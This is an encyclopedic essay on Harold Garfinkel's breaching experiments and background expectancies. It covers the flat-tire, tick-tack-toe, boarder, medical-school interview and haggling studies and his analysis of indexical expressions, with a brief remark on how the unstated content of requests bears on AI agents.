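# Garfinkel's breaching experiments and the unstated content of everyday requests

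## Garfinkel's question and the idea of a breaching experiment

Breaching experiments are demonstrations in which someone deliberately violates an expectation so ordinary that nobody would think to state it, to make the expectation visible. The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel (1917–2011) devised the best-known ones in the 1950s and 1960s, with his students as the experimenters. *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (Garfinkel, 1967) describes a case in which a woman told a student in her car pool that she had had a flat tire on the way to work the day before. The student, who had been instructed to press for clarification while acting as though nothing were unusual, asked her what she meant. She looked stunned for a moment, then turned hostile. "A flat tire is a flat tire," she said, adding that she had meant nothing special by it and that it was a crazy question.

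The question was harmless as a request for information, and she could have answered it by saying which tire was flat or what had punctured it. But she took it as almost an insult. Her remark had left out why the event was worth mentioning and what sort of reply would do, yet she held her listener responsible for knowing both. Garfinkel wanted to find out what people read into each other's words, and how they come to count on one another to do so.

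The question is now also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) agents, which are computer systems that take a goal in ordinary language and act on it over several steps, for instance by editing files, sending messages or paying for things. They are usually built around a model trained to read and write text. An agent receives only the words of a request and whatever context it can reach. If the person also expected something that neither the words nor the context contain, the agent may carry out the request exactly as worded and still do the wrong thing.

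### The problem of order

Garfinkel grew up in Newark, New Jersey, the son of a furniture dealer, and studied accounting before he turned to sociology. He later said that bookkeeping had shaped his ideas about how people account for themselves more than Ludwig Wittgenstein's philosophy had. After serving in the Army Air Corps during the war, he went to Harvard, where he finished a doctorate in 1952 under Talcott Parsons, then the most influential theorist in American sociology. He joined the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1954 and taught there until he retired in 1987.

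Parsons worked on what sociologists call the problem of order, the question of why people who each pursue their own ends manage to live together in a fairly stable way. Thomas Hobbes and the social contract philosophers after him had answered that rational people would see a contract as their only escape from perpetual war. Parsons thought this was backwards. According to the editorial introduction to Garfinkel (2019), *Parsons' Primer*, he held that people can be the rational individuals Hobbes described only within an implicit contract that is already in force. For Parsons, this contract consisted of shared norms that people internalise, meaning that they learn them so thoroughly while growing up that they come to want to follow them. Someone who has internalised a norm against lying avoids lying because she doesn't want to lie, not because she has weighed the consequences of each lie.

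Garfinkel accepted that people hold norms, but he thought the theory lacked a serious treatment of knowledge. Sociologists of the 1950s wrote about internalised norms as motives that drive behaviour. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Ethnomethodology* reconstructs his objection: to achieve something, people have to know their actual circumstances, and to achieve it together, they have to share that knowledge. How do they get this shared knowledge and keep it up to date as the situation changes?

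Suppose all the members of the car pool have internalised the norm of helping a colleague in trouble. When one of them says "I had a flat tire", he might be apologising for being late yesterday, hinting that he needs a lift tomorrow, or making conversation. Following the norm would mean something different in each case, and the norm doesn't determine which case this is. Even a willing listener has to recognise what kind of occasion he is in before he can help.

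Vom Lehn (2017) argues in the encyclopedia article *Ethnomethodology* that rules are too generic to guide or even to define a concrete action. In basketball, for example, the players make the game recognisable as basketball by how they play it, and the rulebook becomes relevant when somebody turns to it, say to call another player's move a violation.

A defender of Parsons could reply that upbringing also teaches people when each norm applies. Perhaps it does, but then most of the explanation depends on that teaching, and somebody has to describe what it consists of. Garfinkel still kept his teacher's idea that dealings between people rest on a prior agreement that none of them negotiated, and he tried to find out what that agreement contains.

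### What Garfinkel took from Schutz

Garfinkel drew on the work of Alfred Schutz, an Austrian-born social theorist in New York whom he met regularly during his Harvard years. Schutz worked in phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes experience from the point of view of the person having it, and he had applied it to ordinary daily life.

Schutz described people as going about their day in the attitude of everyday life. In this attitude, they assume that things are what they appear to be and that other people, in their place, would see those things the same way. A philosopher or a scientist may doubt either assumption as part of the job, but in daily life people set such doubts aside and expect others to do the same. The woman in the car pool assumed that a flat tire was just what it seemed, and that her listener, in her place, would have used the same words and meant the same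 by them. By asking what she meant, the student declined to grant her either assumption.

Schutz also observed that each person comes to a situation with a "stock of knowledge at hand", most of it social in origin and nearly all of it in the form of types and recipes. A passenger boarding a bus knows what bus drivers generally do and how to pay the fare, but doesn't need to know anything about this particular driver or about diesel engines. Such knowledge is approximate, and people revise it as they go. According to the entry *Ethnomethodology*, Schutz concluded that people have to build and maintain mutual understanding from one moment to the next, and that growing up in the same culture is not enough to provide it.

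In *Исследование привычных оснований повседневных действий*, the Russian translation of the second chapter of his book, Garfinkel (1967) acknowledges his debt to Schutz, whom he credits as almost the only sociological theorist to have described what people take for granted in daily life. But Schutz's description was theoretical, and Garfinkel wanted to do empirical research. In his dissertation he had compared Schutz's theory with Parsons's and decided, as vom Lehn recounts, that neither could be used to investigate how people organise their everyday affairs in practice.

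Garfinkel and a colleague, Saul Mendlovitz, introduced the word "ethnomethodology" for the new kind of research at a meeting of the American Sociological Association in 1954, in a paper on how jurors make their talk intelligible as jury deliberation. Jurors have no training in deliberating, yet they manage to conduct a discussion that they and others can recognise as a deliberation, so they must have some way of doing it.

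Anthropologists already used words like "ethnomedicine" for what members of a society believe about medicine and expect each other to know. Garfinkel (2019) explains "ethnomethodology" on that model in *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures (1959)*, a congress paper that was not published in full until sixty years after he wrote it. Its subject is people's own working ideas of how to establish a fact or reach a correct decision. He listed a child and a business executive alongside a physicist, since each has some way of settling what counts as true. Ethnomethodology is thus the study of the methods by which people make their everyday activities orderly and understandable to each other. The "methodology" in the word refers to the methods of the people under study, though it is easy to misread as the name of a research technique.

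### Background expectancies

When people use these methods, they rely on what Garfinkel called background expectancies, the things they take for granted, and assume others take for granted, in interpreting an ordinary scene or remark. These expectancies work as a scheme of interpretation. They let a person see a man kissing a woman on the cheek in a kitchen and recognise a husband home from work, without any sense of having drawn a conclusion. Garfinkel called such features of a scene "seen but unnoticed". The woman in the car pool had made thousands of remarks that listeners let pass without asking what she meant, and she had presumably never remarked on their doing so.

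This is also why a researcher learns little by asking people about the expectancies. People plainly use them, but Garfinkel found that they can say little or nothing when asked exactly what the expectancies are.

An example from outside Garfinkel's work shows how a background expectancy differs from related concepts. A woman lends a stranger her phone to make a call. She expects him to make the call and return the phone without reading her messages. She does not tell him this, and would probably think it rude to do so.

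Departing from a statistical regularity does not by itself give anyone grounds for complaint. In many offices most people go to lunch at around half past twelve. A newcomer could establish this by counting, but a colleague who eats at two does not have to explain why. But the owner of the phone would have a complaint against a stranger who read her messages, even if a survey showed that half of all borrowers do it.

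Her expectation is also not an explicit rule, like a library's notice against bringing in food. A reader can quote the notice, argue about whether it covers chewing gum, or ask the librarian to take it down. The phone's owner gave the stranger no such rule. She could say afterwards what he had done wrong, but she could not have listed beforehand everything he was not to do with the phone, including changing the language settings and ringing her mother.

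Personal preferences often go unstated too, but other people aren't expected to know them. Someone who takes tea without sugar has to tell the host, and doesn't think less of a host who guesses wrong. The owner of the phone, however, assumes that the stranger already knows what she expects, because she thinks any competent adult would. If his excuse was that nobody had told him, she would wonder what was wrong with him.

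That last reaction interested Garfinkel most. He wrote that familiar scenes are "natural facts of life" for the people in them and also moral facts, meaning that people see things as going rightly or wrongly. Sociologists who treat the everyday world as a set of regularities leave out the moral character of familiar scenes, as do theorists who reduce morality to norms that people could recite.

### Making trouble on purpose

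If people use background expectancies without noticing them and cannot list them on request, a researcher needs another way to identify them. Schutz had said that it takes a "special motive" to turn these expectancies into a problem. Outsiders to a way of life may notice its expectancies because they find them strange, so an insider has to find a way to become a stranger for a while.

Garfinkel started with a familiar scene and asked what someone would have to do to bewilder the people in it, make them anxious, ashamed or indignant, and throw their interaction into disorder. He reasoned that whatever disrupted the scene should reveal something about how people ordinarily keep it in order. If asking "what do you mean?" disrupts a conversation about a tire, then such conversations must depend on people letting a great deal pass without asking.

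He noted that, conversely, someone who understood how people routinely produce an orderly scene ought to know how to disrupt it effectively. This makes the idea testable to some extent, since a claim about what people take for granted should then yield a prediction about what will upset them, and that prediction can fail.

The bewilderment of the students' acquaintances shows that they expected something else, but people would also be bewildered by a coin that rolled uphill. They wouldn't be indignant with the coin or demand that it explain itself, as the acquaintances did with the students. One asked, "What's the matter with you?" and then, "Are you sick?" This anger suggests that the expectation is a standard people hold one another to, and not only a habit. Garfinkel concluded that people feel entitled to these features of ordinary talk, and that departures from them "call forth immediate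 attempts to restore a right state of affairs".

The psychologists Solomon Asch and Jerome Bruner had earlier run "incongruity experiments" that, according to the entry *Ethnomethodology*, inspired Garfinkel's. His are usually called breaching experiments, though textbooks also call them crisis experiments and vom Lehn calls them tutorial exercises. Garfinkel wrote that the studies were not properly experimental. He saw them as demonstrations, or "aids to a sluggish imagination", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher Herbert Spiegelberg. For the exercise that includes the flat tire, twenty-three students sought out friends and acquaintances and wrote up twenty-five encounters, so the students who provoked the reactions also recorded them.

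Garfinkel published the demonstrations within five years. People usually cite the 1967 book, but its second chapter, which contains the flat tire demonstration, has the same title as an earlier journal article, Garfinkel (1964), *Studies in the routine grounds of everyday activities*, in *Social Problems*. Garfinkel (1963), *A conception of, and experiments with, "trust" as a condition of stable concerted actions*, is the longest single treatment, a chapter of about fifty pages in a collection on motivation. He used "trust" to mean people's reliance on one another to act on the same basic expectations, whatever they may think of each other's character. He began with games because they have few basic rules and all the players know them, so an experimenter can break one and watch what the other player does.

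## Breaches in games, households and shops

### What counts as a move

In tick-tack-toe, or noughts and crosses, two players take turns marking the squares of a three-by-three grid, and the first to get three marks in a row wins. In his 1963 paper on trust, Garfinkel asked what players take for granted about such rules beyond their wording. He found three expectations, which he called constitutive expectancies.

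A player expects the rules to apply to him regardless of what he wants. In ticktacktoe, he can choose any empty square on the nine-square grid, but he can't add a tenth, even if it would save him from losing.

He also expects the rule to bind his opponent, so she can't mark two squares in one turn even if she is behind or in a hurry.

Finally, he expects her to expect the same of him. After he makes his cross, he assumes that she is counting on him to wait while she moves. If he suspected that she thought he could move twice in a row, he could no longer make sense of her play. If she left his row of two unblocked, for example, he could not tell whether she had been careless or had seen no point in blocking it.

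Garfinkel called the rules that carry all three expectancies the basic rules of a game. Attaching the expectancies to a different set of events produces a different game. In one variant of tick-tack-toe, each player has only three marks, and a row wins only from the fourth turn onwards, so players have to erase their marks one at a time and redraw them in empty squares. Erasing a mark, which doesn't count as a turn in the ordinary game, is a legal turn in this variant.

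Other rules concern how to play well or properly. The basic rules of chess let White open only with a pawn or a knight. White chooses which one to move, and books of openings only give advice about the choice. Watson (2009), in *Constitutive Practices and Garfinkel's Notion of Trust*, gives an example from mixed doubles in tennis. The rules allow a man to hit the ball hard at the body of a woman on the other side, but in club play men are not supposed to do it. If a man does, the other players may think badly of him, but they still understand what he did.

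If a player broke a basic rule of a game, the others would have trouble recognising what was happening, because they rely on those rules to recognise it. Garfinkel pointed out that people at a bridge table see a player lead the ace of spades rather than a hand put down a piece of card, which is all they would see without the rules of bridge.

Garfinkel distinguished ambiguous moves from senseless ones. A move is ambiguous if the other player can't tell which of several things it is, and senseless if he has no set of possibilities to fit it into. In one demonstration, a game of noughts and crosses, the experimenter answered the subject's cross by drawing a nought on a line of the grid instead of in a square. Some subjects told the experimenter not to be silly and to put the mark in a square. Others asked what game this was.

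Garfinkel used "trust" to mean people's reliance on one another to keep to the constitutive expectancies. Watson explains that each party counts on the other to be committed to the activity and competent in it, and to assume the same in return.

Other sociologists have used "trust" differently. James Coleman treated it as a calculated risk, in which a person weighs the chance that someone will prove trustworthy against what she stands to gain or lose. Watson objects that, on Garfinkel's view, people have no information for this calculation until they are already engaged in a shared activity. A chess player has to know that her opponent has offered a draw before she can wonder whether he will honour the offer. Rawls, in *Harold Garfinkel, Ethnomethodology and Workplace Studies*, similarly describes constitutive expectancies as "taken-for-granted methods of producing order that constitute sense".

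### The erased mark

Sixty-seven of Garfinkel's students were the experimenters in the main tick-tack-toe study. Each played against three or more people, and the 253 opponents ranged from five-year-olds to people in their sixties and from family members to strangers. The student invited the opponent to move first, then erased the opponent's mark, moved it to another square and put down her own, trying to give no sign that anything about the game was unusual.

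According to the students' reports, 240 of the 253 subjects reacted to the odd move. About half (131) asked for or demanded an explanation. Another 66 accused or criticised the student, claimed to have seen through the trick, or refused to accept the move. Children aged five to eleven were especially likely to respond in one of these latter ways (29 of 57, compared with 28 of the 146 subjects aged 18 to 35). Nearly three quarters of all subjects held the student responsible for the way the game was going, and only 20 thought they were playing wrongly themselves.

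Garfinkel was most interested in what the subjects thought the student was doing. Thirty of them decided it was a new game, or a new way of playing the old one. A larger group stopped seeing it as tick-tack-toe without settling on another explanation. They suspected a prank, a test, a comment on their stupidity or a veiled sexual advance. The rest still saw it as tick-tack-toe and said the student was cheating.

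| How the subject took the move | Subjects | Little or no disturbance | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new game | 30 | 87% | 10% | 3% |
| Not tick-tack-toe, but nothing else in its place | 114 | 31% | 40% | 29% |
| Still tick-tack-toe, with the student cheating | 103 | 19% | 31% | 50% |

In the ticktacktoe experiment, all of the players saw a student erase their mark and move it to another square. Players who supposed that a new game had begun could treat this as a move in that game, and it hardly bothered them. Those who insisted they were still playing ticktacktoe had to explain a move that its rules don't allow. Cheating doesn't explain it very well either, since cheats normally try not to be seen. Garfinkel concluded that a breach makes least sense to someone who tries to see it as normal while keeping the original rules.

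The differences are too large to put down to chance, but the table doesn't show whether people became annoyed before or after they decided the student was cheating. Someone who was already annoyed may have been more willing to call the student a cheat. It is also unclear what counted as disturbance in the students' reports. In the Russian translation of the paper, the scoring key counts laughter towards strong disturbance and leaves out anger, which looks like a numbering error.

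Garfinkel also reported that disturbance did not depend on the subject's age, how well the two players knew each other, or whether they were of the same sex. The figures support this for acquaintance and sex. A third of the strangers and a third of the relatives showed strong disturbance. The claim about age is more doubtful, because about half of the children showed strong disturbance, compared with 28 per cent of the young adults, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Garfinkel himself remarked that the procedure bewildered children more reliably than adults.

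### Leaving the game

Many of the adults stopped playing, and their relationship with the student didn't change. This made the game a poor guide to ordinary life, where people can't stop so easily. Garfinkel listed other differences. A game ends at a definite point and everyone can see who won, whereas the meaning of a conversation on Tuesday may change because of something that happens on Friday. Players know the basic rules before they start and learn nothing new about them by playing, but a newcomer to an office learns what colleagues expect partly by making mistakes. Garfinkel thought that calling everyday norms "rules of the game" was only a figure of speech.

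He did think the three constitutive expectancies carried over to daily life. To find them there, he took the assumptions Schutz had described and applied the same formula to each. A person makes the assumption, expects others to be bound by it too, and expects them to expect the same of him. One of these assumptions is that two people would see much the same things if they changed places. A man who sees a picture on the wall behind his friend takes it for granted that the friend would see it too if he turned his head.

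Garfinkel imagined a man asking his friend how he liked the picture on the wall behind him. The friend turns round, inspects the wall carefully, turns back and asks, "What picture?" The reply breaches the man's expectation, but Garfinkel admitted that he could not say what would happen next. The man might be badly disoriented, take the reply as a rude comment on his taste in art, or ask his friend how long he had been blind.

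Someone who hears a strange remark could avoid bewilderment by interpreting it differently, just as some subjects thought they were playing a new game. Garfinkel therefore set out the conditions under which a breach should bewilder someone. The person must be unable to dismiss the situation as a joke, a game or an experiment. He must also have too little time to work out a new understanding of it, and must have to work it out alone.

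In one assignment, students went into a shop and treated a customer as a member of staff. At a Sears department store, one student asked a woman near the kettles whether one of them wasn't a little expensive. She agreed that it was. He said he would take it anyway and asked her to wrap it. She edged away and pointed out where the saleswoman was. He told her that inexperience was no excuse for refusing to serve a customer. She flushed with anger and hurried off, looking back once.

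A forty-year-old graduate student tried the exercise at the Athenaeum, a private club at the California Institute of Technology. She walked up to a man standing outside the dining room, asked him for a quiet table on the west side, and asked what was on the menu. When he tried to explain that he was waiting for someone, she interrupted him, spoke to him as if he were a servant, and took him by the arm. He went with her to a free table, pulled out a chair for her, and bowed slightly.

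He was an eminent physicist. When she and a friend of his later told him about the experiment, he said he had thought of calling the porter and of hiding in the men's room. He had wondered whether she was mad, though she looked perfectly normal, and had hoped she would leave him alone if he did as she asked. He was also indignant, and protested that he was Doctor So-and-so and that nobody ordered him about.

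Someone at a nearby table would have seen a waiter seat a guest, so an orderly scene is weak evidence that the people in it understand what is going on. The physicist's indignation also fits a later reading of Garfinkel's argument. In *The Development of Garfinkel's "Trust" Argument from 1947 to 1967*, Turowetz and Rawls (2021) trace the argument to his work with Parsons in the 1940s and read it as the claim that people need a minimum of equality and reciprocity to make sense together at all. By that standard, the trouble at the Athenaeum went beyond a mistake about someone's job, because the student refused to accept any of the physicist's attempts to say who he was.

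### Boarders at home

In the first of Garfinkel's household studies, thirty-three students spent fifteen minutes to an hour at home observing their families as a boarder would, without telling anyone about the assignment. One student described a short, stout man who came in, kissed him on the cheek and asked him about school. The man kissed the younger of two women in the kitchen. At the table, the older woman spoke in a foreign language and the others laughed.

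The student knew who these people were, and presumably what the joke was. Garfinkel noted that such reports left out the family's history and its members' motives and feelings, as though the writer had been watching through a keyhole. The reports were accurate as far as they went, but the students would not accept them as a true picture of their homes.

The students also found the stance hard to keep up. Several grew uncomfortable when they noticed exactly how someone handled a knife and fork or opened a door. They reported bad table manners and a good deal of bickering, but often added that theirs was really a very happy family. One student was surprised at how freely she could use everything in the house. Many were relieved when the time was up and they could be themselves again.

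The students had only watched, so the families had nothing to object to. Garfinkel then assigned forty-nine students to act as boarders. According to Quality Research International's *Researching the Real World*, they had to be polite and circumspect, avoid getting personal, use formal address and speak only when spoken to.

Of the forty-nine students, five refused to try and four tried without success. Four of those who refused were afraid, and the fifth refused because her mother had a weak heart. Of the four families where the attempt failed, two took the performance for a joke from the start and didn't change their minds however long the student continued. A third assumed that something was behind it but didn't care what. In the fourth, the parents remarked that their daughter was being extra nice and must want something, which she would no doubt mention soon.

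In the remaining forty homes, the students reported shock, embarrassment and anger. Relatives called them selfish, inconsiderate and rude, though the students were behaving in ways that would be considered polite in most company. One student asked his mother, in front of her friends, whether she would mind if he took a snack from the refrigerator. She asked what had got into him, since he had taken food from it for years without asking. Another mother, furious that her daughter spoke only when spoken to, began to shout about disrespect, and the student's sister could not calm her down.

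Families looked for explanations in the student's recent life, such as overwork, illness or another quarrel with his fiancée. When he didn't confirm any of these, they often punished him by leaving him alone until he wanted something or by threatening to treat him the same way. One father followed his son into the bedroom, told him he looked unwell and was talking nonsense, and advised him to find a job that didn't keep him up so late. The son thanked him for his concern and said he only wanted some privacy. The father answered that his son had better move out if he couldn't treat his mother decently.

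The parents who thought their daughter wanted a favour weren't upset, because they had an explanation and were content to wait. This resembles the tick-tack-toe result, where subjects who thought they were playing a new game stayed calm. In the angry households, family members couldn't find a motive because each attempt met with more politeness.

Every student eventually explained the assignment, and this restored normal relations, though few of the relatives were amused. One sister, speaking for the whole family, replied, "Please, no more of these experiments. We're not rats, you know." In several homes, the explanation left doubts about which of the student's remarks had been part of the role. The students had struggled to stay in role because nobody treated them as boarders and they often had no idea how a real boarder would have replied. Many became angry in turn and returned to their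 usual ways of quarrelling.

### Doubting without grounds

In another assignment, Garfinkel asked thirty-five students to talk to someone while assuming that hidden motives lay behind whatever the person said, and to act on that assumption. Schutz had held that people need a reason to doubt everyday appearances, so Garfinkel expected the doubted person to demand a reason and get angry when there was none, and the student to feel embarrassed.

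Only two of the thirty-five tried it on strangers. One of them asked a bus driver whether the bus would go down the street she needed. He said it would, but she kept asking for assurances. After giving her several, he asked how many times he had to tell her, shouting so that the whole bus could hear. She fled to the back with cold feet and a burning face, hating the assignment.

Her question was no odder as a request for information the fourth time she asked it than the first. But the driver had already answered it, so asking again implied that his word couldn't be trusted. The woman with the flat tire had taken offence in a similar way.

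In one breach at home, a student hinted to her husband that she doubted he had been playing poker on a night the week before. When he asked what was bothering her, she accused him of evading a subject she had never named. He became gentle and attentive, then gloomy after she confessed to the experiment. The next day he admitted that it had shaken his idea of what she was like. Her insinuations had also provoked remarks that hurt her.

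The prediction about embarrassment mostly failed for students who tried the exercise on friends and relatives. Few felt ashamed, many became genuinely angry, and many said they had enjoyed themselves. One wrote that he had begun by playing someone whom others hated and soon felt that they really did hate him. Garfinkel conceded that his prediction was neither right nor wrong.

### An applicant everyone admired

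Garfinkel designed the medical-school interview to meet all his conditions for bewilderment at once. He interviewed twenty-eight premedical students at the University of California, Los Angeles, each alone for three hours. He posed as a representative of a medical school in the east who wanted to know why admission interviews caused so much stress. The students could not lightly dismiss him because they hoped to enter medical school.

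For the first hour, he asked them what medical schools looked for and how a good candidate should behave. Then he offered to play a recording of a real interview, and all of them were eager to hear it. The recording was fake, and the applicant on it was a boor who spoke ungrammatically, dodged questions, boasted, argued with the interviewer and disparaged other schools. When he asked the students for their opinion, they condemned the applicant at length. One student disliked the applicant's smoking, his way of saying yes and his seeming failure to grasp that the interviewer could decide his future.

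Garfinkel then gave the student facts from the applicant's file, chosen to contradict what the student had just said. He told students who had placed the applicant in the lower class that the applicant's father was vice president of a firm that made pneumatic doors for trains and buses. If a student thought the applicant couldn't get on with people, Garfinkel said the applicant had raised $32,000 for a hospital from thirty large donors.

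The students found explanations for most of this. One suggested that the applicant had shamed the donors into paying, and another that his father must have known them. His excellent science grades were harder to explain, but he could have been a swot, or could have been compensating for feelings of inferiority.

Garfinkel then gave the official verdict. The interviewer, a Dr Gardner, had found the applicant well-bred, courteous, self-reliant and sincere, and had recommended him. Six psychiatrists on the admissions committee had agreed after hearing only the recording. Garfinkel also said that nearly all the other students had agreed, quoting invented figures such as 34 out of 35 or 43 out of 45.

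The students had far fewer explanations for this. They whistled, sighed and fell silent. One asked whether he or the interviewer was crazy. Another, whom Garfinkel had told that 36 of 37 students disagreed with him, thought he should go home, look in the mirror and talk to himself.

Twenty-five of the twenty-eight students believed the deception. Garfinkel reported that seven of these could not resolve the contradiction and suffered badly. Five decided that the school had chosen a good man, and five that it had chosen a boor. Neither view was very stable, and students who could accept Gardner's picture in general could no longer do so when they turned to the details of the recording. Three others kept their distress to themselves and treated the session as a set of problems to solve. Garfinkel described another three individually, which leaves two of the twenty-five unaccounted for.

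The three students who saw through the deception showed no distress during the interview, as Garfinkel's account of the conditions would predict, because they had left the scene by treating it as a trick. One student who believed the deception showed only slight and brief discomfort. He had already been through a real medical-school interview, had excellent contacts and said he would rather be a diplomat. He fits Garfinkel's prediction that a breach would disturb people more the more committed they were to the activity, though he is only one case.

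Twenty-two of the twenty-eight were visibly relieved when Garfinkel revealed the hoax. He had to persuade seven that it had been a hoax, and some wondered whether he was now lying to comfort them. He wrote that he told them whatever was necessary, true or false, to convince them.

The interview set each student against a respected authority and a large invented majority, so it can't show how much of the distress came from losing a background expectancy and how much from being outvoted. Comparing it with tick-tack-toe does show how differently people can assign blame for a breach. In tick-tack-toe, most subjects told the student that she was playing wrongly. In the interview, many of the students who couldn't reconcile Gardner's verdict with what they had heard blamed their own judgement and values, apparently because they assumed that someone had to be at fault and saw nobody else to blame.

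### Why a breach calls for an explanation

Garfinkel at first thought it would matter which expectation his students broke. In some trials, the experimenter chatted casually while standing right up against the other person, which sociologists would have counted as a serious breach. In others, he said hello at the end of a conversation, which they would have called trivial. But both produced anxiety, indignation and demands for an explanation, and Garfinkel admitted that the variety of things that caused nasty surprises seemed endless.

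This indignation did not fit a common sociological explanation of the time, which attributed a society's stability to its members' reverence for its rules. On that explanation, people should be most indignant when someone breaks a rule they hold sacred, but nobody holds sacred the rule that a greeting comes at the start. Garfinkel suggested that people become indignant when someone threatens the normal order of events, regardless of how much they revere the particular rule. In his view, people who react this way assume the other person is a competent member of the same community, bound by the same expectancies. Their demand for an explanation makes sense only on that assumption, because they are treating the other person as someone who knows better and has a reason.

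Accountability is this liability to be called on to explain or justify conduct that departs from what others expect. It has a cognitive side, since the others want to know what is going on, and a moral side, since they think they are entitled to know. The families' questions show how closely the two are connected. By asking "Are you sick?" when a son started asking permission to open the refrigerator, his family suggested both an explanation and an excuse. Illness, overwork or a quarrel with his fiancée would each have made his conduct understandable and partly forgivable. He rejected all three explanations, so his family could neither understand nor excuse what he was doing.

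Even then, the families kept expecting their sons to take food without asking, and they required the sons to explain themselves.

### Haggling over fixed prices

Some departures from ordinary expectations did not cause this kind of trouble. Garfinkel also sent students into shops to bargain over goods with marked prices, although customers there expect to pay the marked price or not buy. Watson mentions this exercise alongside the questions about the flat tire.

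The students dreaded the assignment, especially beforehand and as they walked up to the sales clerk. Once they had made an offer, it usually went better than they had feared, and the clerks seldom became angry. Many students were surprised to find they had a realistic chance of paying less than the marked price, and those who bargained several times often began to enjoy it.

A low offer is unusual in a shop with price tags, but the clerk recognizes it because people often bargain over cars and houses. He can accept the offer, refuse it or fetch the manager, whereas a mother in the boarder study has no such ready response to a son who addresses her like a landlady. In terms of Garfinkel's analysis of games, the customers seem to have been treating the marked price as a basic rule when, in some shops at least, it was closer to a custom of preferred play.

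They could keep making this mistake because they never tested their assumption. A customer who pays the marked price doesn't find out whether the shop would have taken less, and anyone watching sees one more person pay it. At home, the family responded immediately when someone breached the expectancy. In the shop, fear of a scene was often enough to stop the customer from breaching it, so the expectancy could survive whether or not the clerk would have enforced it. Until someone breaches an expectancy, an observer can't tell whether others would defend it or people only assume they would.

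Garfinkel used the bargaining exercise to criticise how social scientists describe the people they study. A sociologist who observes that customers pay the marked price may explain that they have internalised a norm of fixed prices. In this explanation, the customer follows the options her culture lays down and never considers whether the clerk might take less. Garfinkel called this figure a "judgmental dope". He thought psychologists had their own version, whose choices follow from her conditioning or psychiatric history. Theorists create both figures by leaving out the common-sense judgement that real people use from moment to moment.

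A follower of Parsons could answer that the students' dread is how an internalised norm should feel, and that it would keep most people from haggling. That explains the first attempt well. It is less convincing for the students who were enjoying themselves after a few more attempts, since a norm absorbed over a whole upbringing should last longer than that. Their knowledge of shops had changed in the meantime. They had made some offers and seen how the clerks responded, and they judged their chances accordingly.

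## What people say and what they are taken to mean

The students who learned to haggle judged each shop and clerk as they went along, and people do much the same whenever they listen to someone. To record this judgement, Garfinkel asked students to report ordinary conversations. They wrote what the parties had said on the left side of a sheet and what the parties had understood each other to be talking about on the right.

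### A penny in a parking meter

One student reported a conversation with his wife. He told her that Dana had managed to put a penny in a parking meter that day "without being picked up". She asked whether he had taken Dana to the record store, and he answered, "No, to the shoe repair shop." When she asked what for, he said he had got some new laces. She replied that his loafers badly needed new heels.

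A stranger who overheard this conversation would know all the words but miss most of what the couple meant. Until the wife says "him", the stranger could take Dana for a grown woman who has avoided arrest. The question about the record store would sound like a change of subject.

On the right side of the sheet, the student explained that Dana was the couple's four-year-old son. He had been driving the boy home from nursery school that afternoon and had parked in a metered zone. Until then, somebody had always had to lift Dana up to reach the slot. This entry identifies Dana and adds the family history that makes an ordinary act worth reporting.

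The right-hand entry for the wife's question shows that she hadn't changed the subject. She reasoned that if Dana put a penny in a meter, his father must have stopped somewhere with Dana in the car. She already knew that her husband had been to the record store, but not whether he had gone before or after he collected the boy. She was asking whether the meter was outside the record store or whether he had also stopped somewhere else.

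A stranger might well misread his answer too, and conclude from "No, to the shoe repair shop" that he hadn't been to the record store that day. He had stopped there on the way to the nursery school and at the repair shop on the way home, according to Garfinkel's right-hand column. His "no" meant only that Dana hadn't been with him at the record store.

The student's explanation of her last remark contains something closer to criticism. The student wrote that she was thinking he could also have taken his black loafers to the shop, and that he had better see to them soon. Her words only described the state of the shoes. But he had just come home with laces from a shop that repairs heels, so he heard both a missed opportunity and a request.

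The husband wrote both columns, so the entries for his wife's remarks are his account of what she meant. Her replies support his account of his own remarks, since she could hardly have asked about the record store unless she had worked out that he had stopped with Dana in the car. But his account is the only evidence of what she meant by the last remark in the extract, about the loafers, and she might have said that she was only making an observation about shoes.

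### Why the difference in length measures nothing

The couple's six remarks total 46 words and the six explanations nearly 230, about five times as many. The ratio varies widely from line to line. "What for?" takes twenty words to explain, ten times its own length, while the explanation of the remark about the laces is only about three times as long as the remark.

Garfinkel rejected the idea that the difference between the columns measures how much the couple had in common. On that view, the right-hand column would be short for two strangers, longer for newlyweds, and much longer for a couple married for many years. He argued that common understanding can't consist of a "measured amount of shared agreement", even if a researcher limits the topics and ignores every practical difficulty of measuring it.

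One problem is that the length of the explanation depends on who is explaining and to whom. The student mentioned that the shoe with the broken lace was a brown oxford, but not whether it was the left or right shoe. If he had been writing for Dana's grandmother, he could have left out who Dana was. A police officer investigating a theft near the meter would have wanted the name of the street. The couple's understanding of each other would have been the same, but the right-hand column would have been shorter for the grandmother and longer for the officer.

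Garfinkel's own reason is that a remark may not have a definite meaning as soon as someone makes it. To measure what two people agree on, a researcher has to pick a moment and count what they agree on then. Suppose the researcher stops the couple just after the wife asks, "What for?" According to the right-hand column, she knows of one reason why her husband might have gone to the repair shop, though the student doesn't write down what it is. Two lines later she brings up the loafers, and it becomes likely that she had been hoping he had gone there about them. Her question first seemed like simple curiosity, but now it looks more like checking whether he had remembered. A researcher who counted when she asked the question would miss this, and one who counted at the end would include something she had not yet made clear when she asked it.

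The opening remark works in a similar way. The husband could have been starting a conversation about how fast Dana was growing. His wife took it as a remark about where the two of them had been, and he went along with that. If she had replied that Dana would soon need new trousers, the conversation would have been about his growth. Garfinkel observed that each of them waited for the other to say more to find out what they had been talking about, and that both seemed willing to wait. He described this as the "retrospective-prospective sense" of what happens in a conversation. People interpret a remark based on what came before it, and they let what comes next change that interpretation.

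### Indexical expressions and specific vagueness

Philosophers use the word "indexical" for words such as "I", "here" and "today", which refer to different things depending on who says them, where and when. Garfinkel applied it more broadly, to any expression whose sense depends on who says it, to whom, when and for what purpose. He noted that a listener couldn't decide the sense of many of the couple's expressions without knowing or assuming something about the speaker's life and purposes, the circumstances, the earlier conversation, or the relationship between the two people. "The record store" is one example, since the city may have had several. Another is "What for?", which can't be understood without the remark before it.

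A careful speaker can remove some of this dependence on context. The husband could have given the date instead of saying "today" and used Dana's full name. But adding such detail soon obscures the speaker's point. Suppose the wife had said that, as of 4 March, the heels of her husband's black loafers had worn down to six millimetres. An outsider would learn more from this than from what she actually said. But her husband would wonder why she was being so precise, and he would be less likely to notice the hint that he should have taken the shoes in for repair.

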